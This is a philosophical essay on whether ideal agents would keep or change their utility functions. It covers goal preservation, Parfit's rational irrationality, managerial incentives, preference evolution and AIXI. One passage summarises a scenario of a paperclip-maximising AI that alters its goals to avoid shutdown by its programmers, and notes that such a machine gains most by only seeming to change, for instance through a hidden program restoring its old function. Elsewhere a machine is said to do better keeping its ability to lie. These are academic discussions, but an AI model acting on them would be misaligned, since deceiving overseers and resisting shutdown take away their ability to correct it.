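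Jane's refusal depends on the hundredth being part of what she values. If her utility function instead counted the cow's pleasure at whatever rate was correct, and the hundredth were only her best estimate of that rate, the week on the farm could improve her beliefs without changing her function. She would then want to go, at least if the trip was cheap. It could be hard for an observer to tell which of these functions Jane has until someone offers her the trip.

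The model also leaves out some ways an agent's goals might change. It assumes that the agent knows exactly how its acts would modify it, and it covers only changes the agent makes to itself, not changes other people make to it. A man who takes a job in sales and gradually comes to care about nothing but money may never have faced a choice he could recognise as one between utility functions. Theorem 16 does not rule out this change, even if he was a perfect maximiser when he started.

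### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Southan, Ward and Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, their name for instrumental rationality, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. An ends-rational agent might sometimes find good reasons to keep its goal and sometimes to give it up. But people who believe in instrumental convergence want to predict what a superintelligent machine would do even if they know nothing about its ends, so they have to rely on means-rationality alone.

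Means-rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. If an agent gives up a goal, it never seems to break this requirement. Before giving the goal up, it has not yet failed to achieve it. Afterwards, it no longer has the goal, so the requirement no longer applies to it.

In their example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. Before bed on Monday, she decides to abandon this goal. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. She does not turn down any cake while she has the goal, because nobody offers her any on Monday and she has abandoned the goal by Tuesday.

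Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, so keeping one can be rational. They claim only that an agent that abandoned its goal would not be instrumentally irrational, and they do not predict that machines will do this. If a machine kept its goal because its programmers had made the goal impossible to change, that would not be evidence for Omohundro's argument, which is about what an agent would choose.

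Their argument leaves room for other criticisms of someone who abandons a goal. If Jane takes the pill and swaps U_J for U_A, she will get 100 units of pleasure from her dinners instead of 300. A believer in prudence can say that she has made a mistake about her own welfare. But this criticism would not apply to a machine without welfare, and the argument from instrumental convergence is supposed to cover such machines too.

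### Take the means or drop the end

Whether Ronya breaks a requirement depends partly on how we state it. Philosophers have two main versions:

Narrow scope: if you have an end and believe that some means is necessary for it, you ought to take the means.

On the wide-scope reading of instrumental rationality, you ought to make it the case that, if you have an end and believe some means is necessary for it, you take the means.

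The two readings have different implications for someone who gives up an end. Suppose Bob intends to run a marathon in April and believes he must start training in January. On the narrow reading, he ought to train as long as he has this intention. On the wide reading, he ought to avoid intending to run while not training, either by training or by deciding not to run.

On the wide reading, Ronya does nothing wrong on Monday. If she must keep her goal in order to eat the cake, she can either keep it or give up the end of eating the cake, and abandoning the goal is a way of giving up that end. On the narrow reading, she ought to keep the goal for as long as she has it, so her decision to abandon it looks like a violation. But the narrow reading would also require the ruler who wants to stay in power to intend his rival's murder.

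The wide reading still forbids having an end while declining to take the means, even briefly. Ronya avoids this if she drops the goal the moment she decides to. But she could decide on Monday to swallow a pill that will remove the goal at midnight. If she still fully intends at ten o'clock to eat the cake, she has an end and is knowingly preventing its fulfilment. A defender could answer that nobody who takes such a pill still intends to eat the cake. That may be true of Ronya, since she seems willing to go without it.

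People also have many ends. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which cites Southan and colleagues among the critics of instrumental convergence, observes that self-preservation may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals taken as a whole. The same is true of preserving a goal. If Bob gives up the marathon to spend his weekends with his children, he drops one end for the sake of others, and his underlying utility function may be unchanged. Replacing an ideal agent's whole utility function is much more drastic. The function already takes account of everything she wants, so she has no other current values that could give her a reason to replace it.

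### Marian and the "goal preserve" button

The most natural objection to the timing argument, which Southan and colleagues call the delay objection, is that an agent can be irrational in advance. A critic has made this objection using a simplified version of one of their cases. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish the wall. She knows all this but does not press the button.

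According to the timing argument, Marian is rational throughout. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and stops on the second, when she no longer has it. The critic replies that she is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that she must press the button for this to happen.

Southan and colleagues accept that it is normally irrational to ensure that one will lack the means to one's goal. If Marian left her brushes to harden overnight, they could criticise her for it that same evening. They make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. If the brushes are hard, Marian will still want to paint tomorrow but be unable to, so she will fail at a goal she has. If she has lost the goal, the wall will be left half-painted, but she will not have failed at any goal she has at the time.

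This answer puts too much weight on the moment of failure. Whether a person is rational about means does not depend on whether she succeeds. If Marian ruins her brushes and a neighbour unexpectedly lends her new ones, she will finish the wall, but leaving the brushes out was still foolish. If she looks after her brushes and a lorry then demolishes the wall, she has failed, but nobody can fault her reasoning. Her rationality depends on whether she took the steps she believed necessary when she had the chance, and pressing the button was one of those steps.

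Brunero's *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence* gives some independent support for placing the fault at the earlier time. Brunero argues, against a theory proposed by the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum, that a person can be instrumentally irrational about something she intends to do before she has begun to do it. If so, there is no general reason to wait until Tuesday to judge what someone did on Monday.

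Some critics go further and question whether an agent that is indifferent to losing its goal really has the goal. If an employee tells her boss that her goal is to finish a report, but is equally happy to take a pill that will make her forget about it, the boss may reasonably doubt her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar suggestion, that having an intention or a desire partly consists in having some tendency towards instrumental rationality. Southan and colleagues use a broader notion, on which a goal is any end that an agent pursues for its own sake, because a superintelligent machine might not care about its goals in the way people do. But a broader notion of a goal is less like a utility function, which by definition ranks the future in which the wall is blue above the one in which it is half white.

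### Today's function or each day's own

Critics have also suspected that the timing argument depends on a strange way of adding up the future. Jane could score her dinners in either of these ways:

Today's function: U_today(dinner 1) + U_today(dinner 2) + … + U_today(dinner 100)

Each day's own: U_day 1(dinner 1) + U_day 2(dinner 2) + … + U_day 100(dinner 100)

If Jane never changes her function, the two sums are the same. They come apart when she considers a pill:

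| Jane's choice | Today's function | Each day's own |
|---|---|---|
| Has U_J: keep it | 300 | 300 |
| Has U_J: switch to U_A | 100 | 100 |
| Has U_A: keep it | 100 | 100 |
| Has U_A: switch to U_J | −4,700 | 300 |

If Jane judges her future by today's function, she keeps whichever function she has. If she instead scores each day by the function she has that day and adds up the scores, she would keep U_J but trade U_A for it. This doesn't show that U_J is better, because multiplying U_A by four would raise its total to 400 and reverse the result. A Jane who used this sum would also trade either function for U_B, as the hedonistic Jane did.

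An agent might also be indifferent to changing its goal because it does not look ahead. Suppose a machine that wants paperclips has two options. Both make 10 paperclips immediately, but one also changes its goal to making cakes. If the machine considers only the next step, the two options are equally good. If it considers 100 steps, and would make 10 paperclips at each step with its current goal, keeping that goal yields 1,000 paperclips and changing it yields only the first 10.

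Southan and colleagues need neither assumption. Their agent can look as far ahead as it likes, and it need not want to be satisfied by its future goals. It can judge by its current goal and still regard a future failure as irrelevant if it will no longer have that goal by then. A critic of the Ronya case counted one failure if she abandons her goal, because someone will offer her cake and she will not eat it. Southan and colleagues count no failures, because by Tuesday, when she doesn't fulfil the goal, it will no longer be hers.

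By their count, Jane has no failures whether she keeps U_J and eats hamburgers or switches to U_A and eats vegetables. An ideal agent never falls short of the function she has at the time, so this count rates every pill equally. But if Jane holds U_J, she wants pleasure for herself, not to avoid falling short of whatever function she happens to have. Taking the pill gives her 200 fewer units of pleasure, and by U_J that loss is the same size whether or not she will mind it.

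Some human goals do seem to work as the timing argument requires. A man may want to see a film tonight only on condition that he still feels like it by then. If the wish fades, he loses nothing by staying at home, so he has no reason to take a pill beforehand to preserve it. Ronya's goal sounds like this, which is perhaps why she seems reasonable. A mother's wish for her daughter to be safe is different. She would be horrified by a pill that made her stop caring, and being told that she would feel fine about it afterwards would not reassure her. Southan and colleagues could say that she believes it would be wrong to abandon her daughter, and that people who argue from instrumental convergence cannot assume that a machine has moral beliefs. But an egoist like Jane does not need a moral belief to refuse U_A.

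We can write both kinds of goal as utility functions. One version of Ronya's function takes away a point each time she declines cake, and the other takes away a point only if she still has the goal when she declines it. Abandoning the goal on Monday loses her a point under the first version but not under the second, so a perfect maximiser of the second could either keep the goal or abandon it. Everitt and colleagues exclude functions of the second kind, because they assume that utility depends on what happens in the world and not on how the agent has modified itself. Omohundro's conclusion therefore does not hold for every utility function. It does hold for U_J, which counts Jane's pleasure on each of the hundred days, and U_A, which counts everyone's, regardless of what Jane wants by then.

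## When does it pay to adopt a different utility function?

Jane had reason to refuse a pill that would change only what she ordered, but a change of utility function often has other effects. Friends, enemies and competitors may treat a person differently once they know what she wants, and what she wants can also affect how much she enjoys her life. Because of these effects, adopting a different utility function may lead to a better outcome, as judged by her current one.

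Suppose Bob will spend his evenings only with someone who cares about animals for their own sake, and his company would add 3 units of pleasure to each of Jane's dinners. If she keeps "maximise Jane's pleasure" (U_J), she eats 100 hamburgers alone and gets 300 units. If she takes the pill, which changes her utility function to "maximise pleasure" (U_A), she eats 100 plates of vegetables with Bob and gets 100 × (1 + 3) = 400. Judged by U_J, she should take the pill. If Bob's company added less than 2 units per dinner, she should keep U_J, regardless of how much the cows suffered.

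Jane would do even better if she could fool Bob and eat hamburgers whenever he was away. But Bob can tell whether she wants something or only says she does, so she has a reason to change what she actually wants.

### Making oneself impossible to threaten

Parfit (1984) took a more violent example from the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed man breaks into a father's house and threatens to start shooting the children unless the father opens a safe full of gold within five minutes. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the father hands over the gold, the man may kill the whole family so that nobody can identify his car. If the father refuses, the man may kill a child to show that he is serious.

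The father drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He tells the man that he loves his children and therefore asks him to kill them. When the man tortures him, the father says it is agony and asks for more. Threats are now useless, and the man can only flee. The father might hurt someone while irrational, but he has no gun, and the risk is much smaller than the one he faced before.

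Parfit called this "rational irrationality". It was rational for the father to take the drug, and it would be irrational to take an antidote while the robber was still in the house, but what he does under the drug's influence is still irrational. Parfit therefore rejected the principle that an act cannot be irrational if it comes from a motive that it was rational to acquire and would be irrational to lose. The philosopher David Gauthier defended a view closer to that principle, and argued that acting morally can be rational even when we know it will be worse for us. Parfit replied to this argument in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001).

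Their disagreement matters less if the agent's utility function really changes. In another of Parfit's cases, a driver's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He offers a stranger a reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. The driver cannot lie convincingly and never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying will only cost him money, so he knows he will not pay. The stranger can see this and leaves him there. The driver can't solve the problem by deciding now to pay, because he can't decide to do something he knows he will not do.

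Let us put Jane in his place, and say that the lift is worth 100 units to her and the reward costs her 20. With U_J she is stranded and gets nothing. Suppose she had a function that took away 50 units for every promise she broke:

U_P = U_J − 50 × (number of promises Jane breaks)

Once home, she would lose 20 by paying and 50 by refusing, so she would pay. The stranger can see this and gives her the lift. Measured by U_J, she ends up 80 units better off. Paying the reward is a mistake according to U_J, but she no longer holds U_J, and on the purely instrumental view she never acts irrationally. Parfit's father is different if the drug merely scrambles his thinking, because his actions then serve no utility function.

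### Managers who want to sell too much

Economists have worked out a commercial version of this in detail. Two firms make the same product, and each manager chooses how much to make without seeing the other's choice. If the firms make q₁ and q₂ units, the price minus the cost of making a unit is 12 − q₁ − q₂, so the first firm's profit is

profit₁ = q₁ × (12 − q₁ − q₂)

A manager who cares only about profit does best by making (12 − q₂) / 2 units, half of what the other firm leaves. Both managers can do this at once only if each makes 4 units. The margin is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

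Suppose the first owner hires a manager who values each unit sold at 3 beyond the profit on it. This manager makes (15 − q₂) / 2 units. The rival manager knows this and still makes (12 − q₁) / 2. Both rules hold when the first firm makes 6 units and the rival makes 3. The margin falls to 3, but the first firm's profit rises to 18 and the rival earns only 9, so the first owner gains by hiring a manager who values sales as well as profit.

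With a bonus of b, the firm makes (12 + 2b) / 3 units at a margin of (12 − b) / 3. Profit is the product of the two, so the owner does best by setting b to 3. If b were 6, the firm would make 8 units and the rival 2, and profit would be back at 16.

The rival's owner can do the same. If each owner chooses the best bonus given the other's, both bonuses are 2.4, and each firm makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52.

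| | Rival seeks profit only | Rival adds a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| First firm seeks profit only | 16 each | First firm 9, rival 18 |
| First firm adds a bonus | First firm 18, rival 9 | 11.52 each |

The owners face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by using a bonus whatever the other does, yet both would earn more if neither used one.

John Vickers proposed a contract of this kind in 1985. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied a similar one that pays managers for a mixture of profit and sales revenue. The example depends on their assumption that each manager knows how the other is paid. If the first manager's bonus were secret, the rival would expect an ordinary profit-seeker and make 4 units. The manager with the bonus would make 5.5, the margin would be 2.5, and his firm would earn 13.75, less than the 16 it would have earned without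 the bonus.

An announcement without a bonus would not work either. If the rival believed it and made 3 units, a manager who cared only about profit would make 4.5 units, which earn 20.25, rather than 6, which earn only 18. The rival can work this out, so it has no reason to believe the announcement.

The best change also depends on the kind of competition. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms sell slightly different products and compete by setting prices, each owner wants a manager who is reluctant to sell. This manager sets a high price, which encourages the rival to raise its own, and both firms earn more than they would with managers who sought only profit. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it gains nothing from distorting the manager's aims. The distortion also disappears when very many firms compete.

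An owner who bargains with her manager over the bonus may not get the one she wants. Fanti, Gori and Sodini, in *Managerial delegation theory revisited*, show that managers with more bargaining power obtain larger bonuses and produce too much. Once managers hold more than one third of the bargaining power, a firm whose rival seeks only profit does better to seek only profit too, so both firms can settle on that goal.

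Some evidence suggests that real firms behave like this. Bloomfield studied a rule that forced public companies to disclose executive pay in detail. Large firms that compete on quantity responded by tying pay to revenue, but smaller firms and firms that compete on price did not. The theory predicts this pattern if disclosure makes the bonus useful.

### Conditions for a change to pay

An owner keeps her own aim and changes somebody else's. A machine that could rewrite itself would be in both positions, as the owner today and the manager tomorrow. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, consider when a machine with general intelligence would want to do this. They think three conditions account for most cases:

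1. The machine expects to do better after the change, as measured by its old utility function.
2. It cares how other agents will interact with it.
3. Others can observe its utility function, at least in part.

The first is the test that Jane applied to Bob's company. The second excludes a machine so powerful that it doesn't need to worry about how anyone treats it. Without the third, nobody would have a reason to treat the machine differently. Omohundro argued that intelligent systems tend to preserve their goals, but he had already allowed an exception of this kind. A system might add to its utility function a wish for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and reveal this wish to deter attackers.

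Miller and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a story about a machine that wants only paperclips and fears that its programmers will switch it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it changes its function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, and later rewrites its code so that they can verify the change. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off.

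Being visibly committed does not always help. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one who is known to be someone who would rather get nothing than accept less than $80 will probably get $80. But if both agents are like this, they will get nothing, because no split gives each of them $80.

Honesty can also be a disadvantage. In another of their examples, a machine defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will go away, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who is unsure will only raid the fields. Suppose the machine loses 2 units in a raid and 10 if the castle is destroyed. If everyone knows that the machine can lie, the attacker learns nothing from its reports and always raids, so the machine always loses 2. If everyone knows that the machine cannot lie, it will announce when the castle is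 strong, so the attacker will take silence as a sign of weakness. The machine then loses nothing half the time and 10 the other half, or 5 on average. It should therefore keep its ability to lie, but if it lost 6 in a raid, it should give that ability up.

A series of changes can also end badly even if each one passes the first condition. Miller and colleagues imagine one machine that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. To trust each other, both adopt a function that gives the two products equal weight. A stronger machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its function. Suppose that war would leave 100 of each product, while surrender would produce 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Their shared function scores war at 100 and surrender at 150, so they surrender, and the first machine ends up hating paperclips, which were all it originally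 wanted.

The first machine could have protected itself by including in the shared function a heavy penalty for any further change that would reduce the number of paperclips. But its partner would suspect other precautions, such as a hidden program that would restore the machine's old function later. The first machine does best if it only seems to have changed, so other agents will look for evidence that is hard to fake, and providing that evidence may use up the benefit of changing.

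Miller and colleagues present their cases as counterexamples to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which says that the thesis holds in every environment. They accept a weaker version, which says that almost every pairing of goal and intelligence is possible in some environment. They also speculate that machines competing fiercely for survival might all end up with nearly the same utility function, because each would give up most of its original goals to become a better ally or a less attractive target. This would happen only if the machines failed to agree on a limit to such changes, just as the two firms would have gained from agreeing not to pay bonuses.

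### Which preferences spread

Economists have reached similar results without supposing that anyone chooses what to want. In their models, people act on their preferences, but material payoffs determine which preferences become more common. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, found that a stable outcome must be efficient if people can see each other's preferences. If they cannot, it must be a Nash equilibrium, in which no one could get a higher material payoff by changing only their own action.

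The two firms earn 16 each as profit-seekers, but they would earn 18 each if both made only 3 units. Suppose a new type of manager makes 3 units when he meets his own kind and 4 when he meets anyone else. He earns 18 with his own kind and 16 with the rest, so his type spreads. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* uses the established name for this strategy, the "secret handshake". If managers could not recognise each other, one who made 3 units would usually face a rival making 4 and earn 15, so his type would die out.

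When bonuses were observable, the firms earned only 11.52 each, which is far from efficient, because the owners could choose only a bonus per unit. Dekel and colleagues allow every possible preference, including ones that support the handshake.

Even with narrower sets of preferences, *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) shows that in almost every game a player benefits from some departure from their actual payoffs, and that selection will not eliminate such departures. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) reviews the field and concludes that evolution favours material self-interest only if preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed.

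Dekel and colleagues found that a signal that fully reveals the other person's preferences can upset an otherwise stable outcome, even if people rarely receive it. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that an almost uninformative signal does not have this effect, however often people receive it.

### The paradox of hedonism

Jane may have reason to give up U_J even if nobody else ever finds out what she wants. As Parfit put it, hedonists have long known that happiness is harder to achieve when one aims at it. He called a theory indirectly self-defeating for a person if trying to achieve the aims it gives her would make her achieve them less well.

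Sometimes an agent would do better with a different utility function because it is incompetent at pursuing its current one. A thief who steals whenever he thinks he can get away with it may often be wrong and end up in prison. Parfit thought this was a fault in the thief, not in the theory the thief follows, and an ideal agent would avoid it. Parfit was more interested in people who would be worse off if they were purely self-interested, even if they never made a mistake.

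His example is Kate, a writer who wants above all to write good books. Because she cares so much, she loves her work, but she also works until she collapses and becomes depressed. Suppose the work gives her 100 units of pleasure a year and the collapses take away 30. If she cared less about her books, she would stop in time, but the work would bore her and give her only 20. Her net pleasure is therefore 70 units a year if she cares most about her books and 20 if she cares less. She would like to care as much as she does now and still stop in time, but people like Kate cannot do both.

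Greater computing power would not solve Kate's problem, because she already knows that overwork is bad for her. Her problem is that her enjoyment depends on wanting something other than enjoyment. Unless a theorist stipulates that an ideal agent's pleasure does not depend on her motives, an ideal agent with U_J might have to give up U_J to get the most pleasure. Miller and colleagues' second and third conditions do not apply here, since Kate would gain from her love of books even on a desert island.

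Parfit denied that such cases refute the self-interest theory. The theory gives Kate the aim that her life should go as well as possible for her, not the aim of being a self-interested person. It implies that she should keep her love of books, so she could not blame the theory if she lost that love and became bored. A doctor who advises a patient to move to a healthier climate is likewise not at fault if the patient stays and dies.

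They also do not show that the new aim is correct. Parfit imagined that everyone had become unable to lie, and that people could become trustworthy only by believing that it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for them. The self-interest theory would then imply that they should hire hypnotists to give them this belief. But the belief is false if the theory is true, and if the theory is false, its implications cannot support the belief. Similarly, Jane adopted U_A because Bob's company would give her pleasure, which is no evidence that the cows' pleasure matters.

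### Wanting something to live for

A person may also set out to acquire a new end because she lacks one. In *Choosing Ends*, the philosopher David Schmidtz used the term "maieutic", from the Greek for midwifery, for ends that we achieve by coming to have other ends. Settling on a career is one such end, and finding something to live for is another. Someone who wants to settle on a career can do so by committing herself to medicine. She can have chosen medicine as a means to that end and still practise it for its own sake, because by the time she treats patients she has already settled on a career.

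An end that someone adopts for its benefits can still become final. Suppose a widower takes up beekeeping because he wants something to live for. If the bees are only a means to feeling better, he should be willing to exchange them for a pill that makes him feel just as good. But a man who would make that exchange has probably not found something to live for. If he would refuse the pill because he wants the bees to thrive, they have become a final end, whatever first led him to them. Similarly, a couple may have a child to save their marriage and then love her for her own sake, even after they divorce.

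His utility function now contains a term for the bees, and he had good reason by his old function to add it. One could object that he always wanted to care about something and see it flourish, so only his means have changed. That describes him well if he would have been just as glad to end up caring about trains instead, but not if he now regards losing the bees as a loss even when he is certain to find trains just as absorbing.

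The purely instrumental view can accommodate all this. Fehige's statement of it makes an exception for cases that affect how far we attain our ends, and the widower's is such a case. But he already had to want something to live for, and his success with the bees does not show that a person without this wish would be irrational.

### Rewards for a limited learner

A designer can also have reason to give an agent a different aim from the designer's own if the agent is not very good at pursuing aims. Around 2010 the computer scientists Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg studied this in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Designers had usually rewarded a program for what they wanted it to achieve. Singh and his colleagues asked instead which reward would make the program behave best by the designer's standard.

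In one simulation, a creature could eat only when it was not thirsty, and the designer's score counted only the time it spent not hungry. Creatures scored higher if their reward also depended on thirst. A creature rewarded only for not being hungry had to discover that drinking was worthwhile.

A simpler case shows why this can happen. Suppose a program can look three steps ahead and the only food is ten steps away along a corridor. If it gets a reward only for eating, every move it can foresee scores zero, and it may wander near the start. If it also gets a small reward for each new square it enters, it will explore the corridor and find the food, even though the designer does not care about new squares.

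Later researchers had programs learn such rewards. Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Singh reported in 2018 that adding a learned reward improved performance on most of the video games and other tasks they tried. In 2020 Zheng and a larger group had programs learn rewards over many simulated lifetimes, and found that these rewards could give new learners knowledge about what was worth exploring.

None of this helps a learner without limits. If an agent already makes the best choices by the designer's function, including how much to explore, adopting another function can't improve its results by the designer's, as with Jane's dinners. Sorg, Singh and Lewis found the same tendency in planning programs, which gained less from a different reward the further ahead they could look. A program that could see the whole corridor would walk straight to the food, and a reward for new squares could only cause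 detours.

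## How should a theory of ideal agents treat the choice of a utility function?

Even an agent with good reason to change its utility function judges the change by its current one. A theorist of ideal agents therefore has to decide how to treat their initial function. She can leave it unspecified for someone else to choose, rule that agents with certain functions are not ideal, or make the agent uncertain about what to value. The table compares these options on some earlier cases. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1.

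| | Function left blank | Some functions excluded | Agent uncertain what to value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane takes the drink | Mistake under U_J or U_A | Mistake under U_J or U_A | Mistake, because U_J and U_A agree |
| Jane holds or leans towards U_J and eats the hamburger | No mistake | Mistake if the theorist excludes U_J | Depends on her credences and on a common scale |
| A man indifferent to Tuesdays chooses agony on one | No mistake | Mistake if the theorist excludes his function | Mistake if he gives even a small credence to Tuesdays counting |
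| What someone has to supply | The function | An argument for the exclusions | Credences, a scale and a rule for learning |

### A blank to fill in

Most decision theorists leave the function blank. AIXI, the unbuildable agent that maximises whatever reward it gets, is a clear example. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. At each step it acts and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't know what kind of environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could describe. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) gives the full formula. In simplified form, AIXI chooses the action with the highest value of

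Σ w(ν) · E_ν[ r₁ + γ · r₂ + γ² · r₃ + … ]

The sum runs over the possible environments ν. E_ν is the expected value if ν is the true environment and AIXI keeps choosing well, r₁ is the next reward, and γ discounts later rewards. The weight w(ν) is initially proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20. AIXI revises the weights as it learns more.

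AIXI's formula does not specify what earns the reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI treats the reward function as another thing to learn about the world. If AIXI cooked for a woman named Jane, it would learn to serve hamburgers if its designer tied the reward to her pleasure, or vegetables if the reward depended on everyone's pleasure.

Shane Legg and Hutter took the same approach to measuring intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) reviews definitions by psychologists and concludes that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent π then gets the score

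Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where V is the total reward that π can expect in environment μ. As *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) explains, Legg and Hutter allow only environments that limit this total, so that they can compare agents over an endless series of steps. AIXI is the most intelligent agent by this measure, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) adds that the definition places no restrictions on an agent's inner workings, as long as it can act and receive a reward signal.

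The measure leaves open what earns reward, but it assumes that an intelligent agent wants reward. Suppose we test two agents on 100 dinners in each of two equally simple environments. One environment gives a reward of 0.01 for each hamburger and nothing for vegetables, and the other does the reverse. An agent that wants reward soon learns which food earns it and scores close to 1 in both. Jane holds U_J and doesn't care about the reward signal, so she eats hamburgers throughout. She scores 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, although she has made no mistake by her own standard.

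*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) removes this assumption from AIXI by letting the agent maximise a utility function over its whole history. The function must be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to the total. Without some such condition, there may be no best choice. Suppose Jane lives for ever and owns a bottle of wine that improves with age. She scores 1 − 1/n if she drinks it in year n, and 0 if she never drinks it. Whatever year she chooses, the next would score higher, so no amount of computing power would let her maximise this function. This limits which utility functions an ideal agent can have, but the limit has nothing to do with whose pleasure counts.

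The designer also has to decide how the agent should value time and death. *Universal Intelligence* compares an agent that earns 0.9 at every step with one that averages 0.2 for 80 steps while it explores and then earns 1 at every step. The first agent is ahead by 90 to 36 after 100 steps, but behind by 900 to 936 after 1,000. *From AGI to ASI* accepts that there is no uniquely correct way to weigh near rewards against distant ones when a task has no end. The designer's choice is much like Jane's choice between caring about her whole life and caring only about tonight.

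In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent chooses between a safe policy that earns 1 at every step and a risky policy that earns 2 but has a 50% chance at each step that everything ends before the agent collects. If successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and everything after the end counts as zero, the safe policy is worth 1 and the risky one 2/3. If we subtract 3 from every reward, the safe policy is worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent now prefers the risky one. The preference changes because the subtraction lowers the value of continuing but leaves the value of ending at zero, whereas adding the same constant to every outcome's utility would leave the preference unchanged.

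Some philosophers judge decision theories by their results, but this approach may not give us a way to judge utility functions. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist, who tests whether a drug treats a disease but does not define "disease". Greene's main test is Newcomb's problem. In one version, a psychologist who is very good at predicting choices offers Jane $1,000. He says that last Friday he put $1 million in her account if he predicted that she would refuse, and nothing if he predicted that she would accept. Accepting leaves her $1,000 better off whatever he did on Friday. But people whose decision theory recommends refusing tend to end up with the million, while the others tend to get only the thousand. Greene thinks we should compare the effects of holding each theory, not the effects of each act, and this comparison favors theories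 that recommend refusing.

This comparison works because everyone in the example wants money. To compare utility functions, we must first decide what to count. For instance, which of U_J and U_A did better over Jane's 100 dinners depended on whether we counted the cows' pleasure. Greene does not claim otherwise, since he holds that decision theory is not concerned with ultimate aims.

A theory that leaves the utility function unspecified can guide any agent, and it explains why Jane's drink is a mistake under both functions. It cannot explain why so many people think the man who is indifferent to Tuesdays is irrational. It also leaves the choice of function to ethics or, for a machine, to a designer. *Ideal agent*, a page by the AI safety research group Dovetail, lists an ideal "value representation" among the parts of an ideal agent, but it discusses how far up a preference ordering an agent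 can move the world rather than which ordering the agent should have.

### Excluding some functions

Beliefs provide a reason to think that a theory of ideal agents is too permissive if it allows any utility function. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a version of AIXI with a "dogmatic prior", which strongly believes, before observing anything, that it will get zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy. It may therefore never depart from the policy and never discover that it was wrong. Its beliefs are coherent, but few people would call it ideal. If some coherent beliefs disqualify an agent from being ideal, perhaps some coherent utility functions do too.

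Anyone who excludes some utility functions needs a test that doesn't assume the answer. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, the philosopher Michael Smith (2024) revisits a test he proposed in 1994, on which a final desire is beyond rational criticism only if all ideal reasoners would come to share it. Every possible ideal reasoner would have to agree, so chance agreement among actual people would not be enough. Even if everyone alive wanted only to maximize pleasure in the world, as U_A requires, people in other circumstances might have wanted something else.

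Smith now concedes that he failed to show that ideal reasoners always agree. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's arguments carefully. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who bases morality on principles that people could agree to. If ideal reasoners always agree, at least one of the two must have started from bad premises. But we cannot identify the good premises as the ones that lead to the truth about what is desirable, because the argument was supposed to establish that there is such a truth.

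Smith's new argument starts from what an agent is. Some kinds of thing come with a standard of success. A good parasite is one that lives successfully off its host, and we can rank parasites by this standard without approving of them. He thinks we can rank agents in the same way without any moral assumptions. On a Humean account, the best agent would be excellent at knowing the world and at satisfying her desires, whatever they were.

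These two abilities can conflict. Suppose Jane wants to believe that cows feel nothing. If she were perfect at satisfying her desires, she would believe it whether or not it was true, but if she were perfect at knowing the world, she would believe it only if it was true. An agent without this conflict would be more coherent, so an ideal agent would have an overriding desire not to interfere with her own ability to know things. Similar reasoning applies to her future knowledge and her ability to satisfy her desires. The argument then extends this concern to everyone whose abilities depend on what she does, on the grounds that stopping at her own would be arbitrary. Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, arrives at two moral principles that people have to weigh against each other, one similar to a deontological rule and the other to a requirement to produce good results.

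If this argument works, it excludes U_J. Smith counts kangaroos, magpies and sharks as agents, so cows are presumably agents too, and killing a cow ends its ability to satisfy any desire. But the argument also excludes U_A. If Jane held U_A, she would deceive or kill someone whenever this produced more pleasure overall, so she would have no overriding desire not to interfere.

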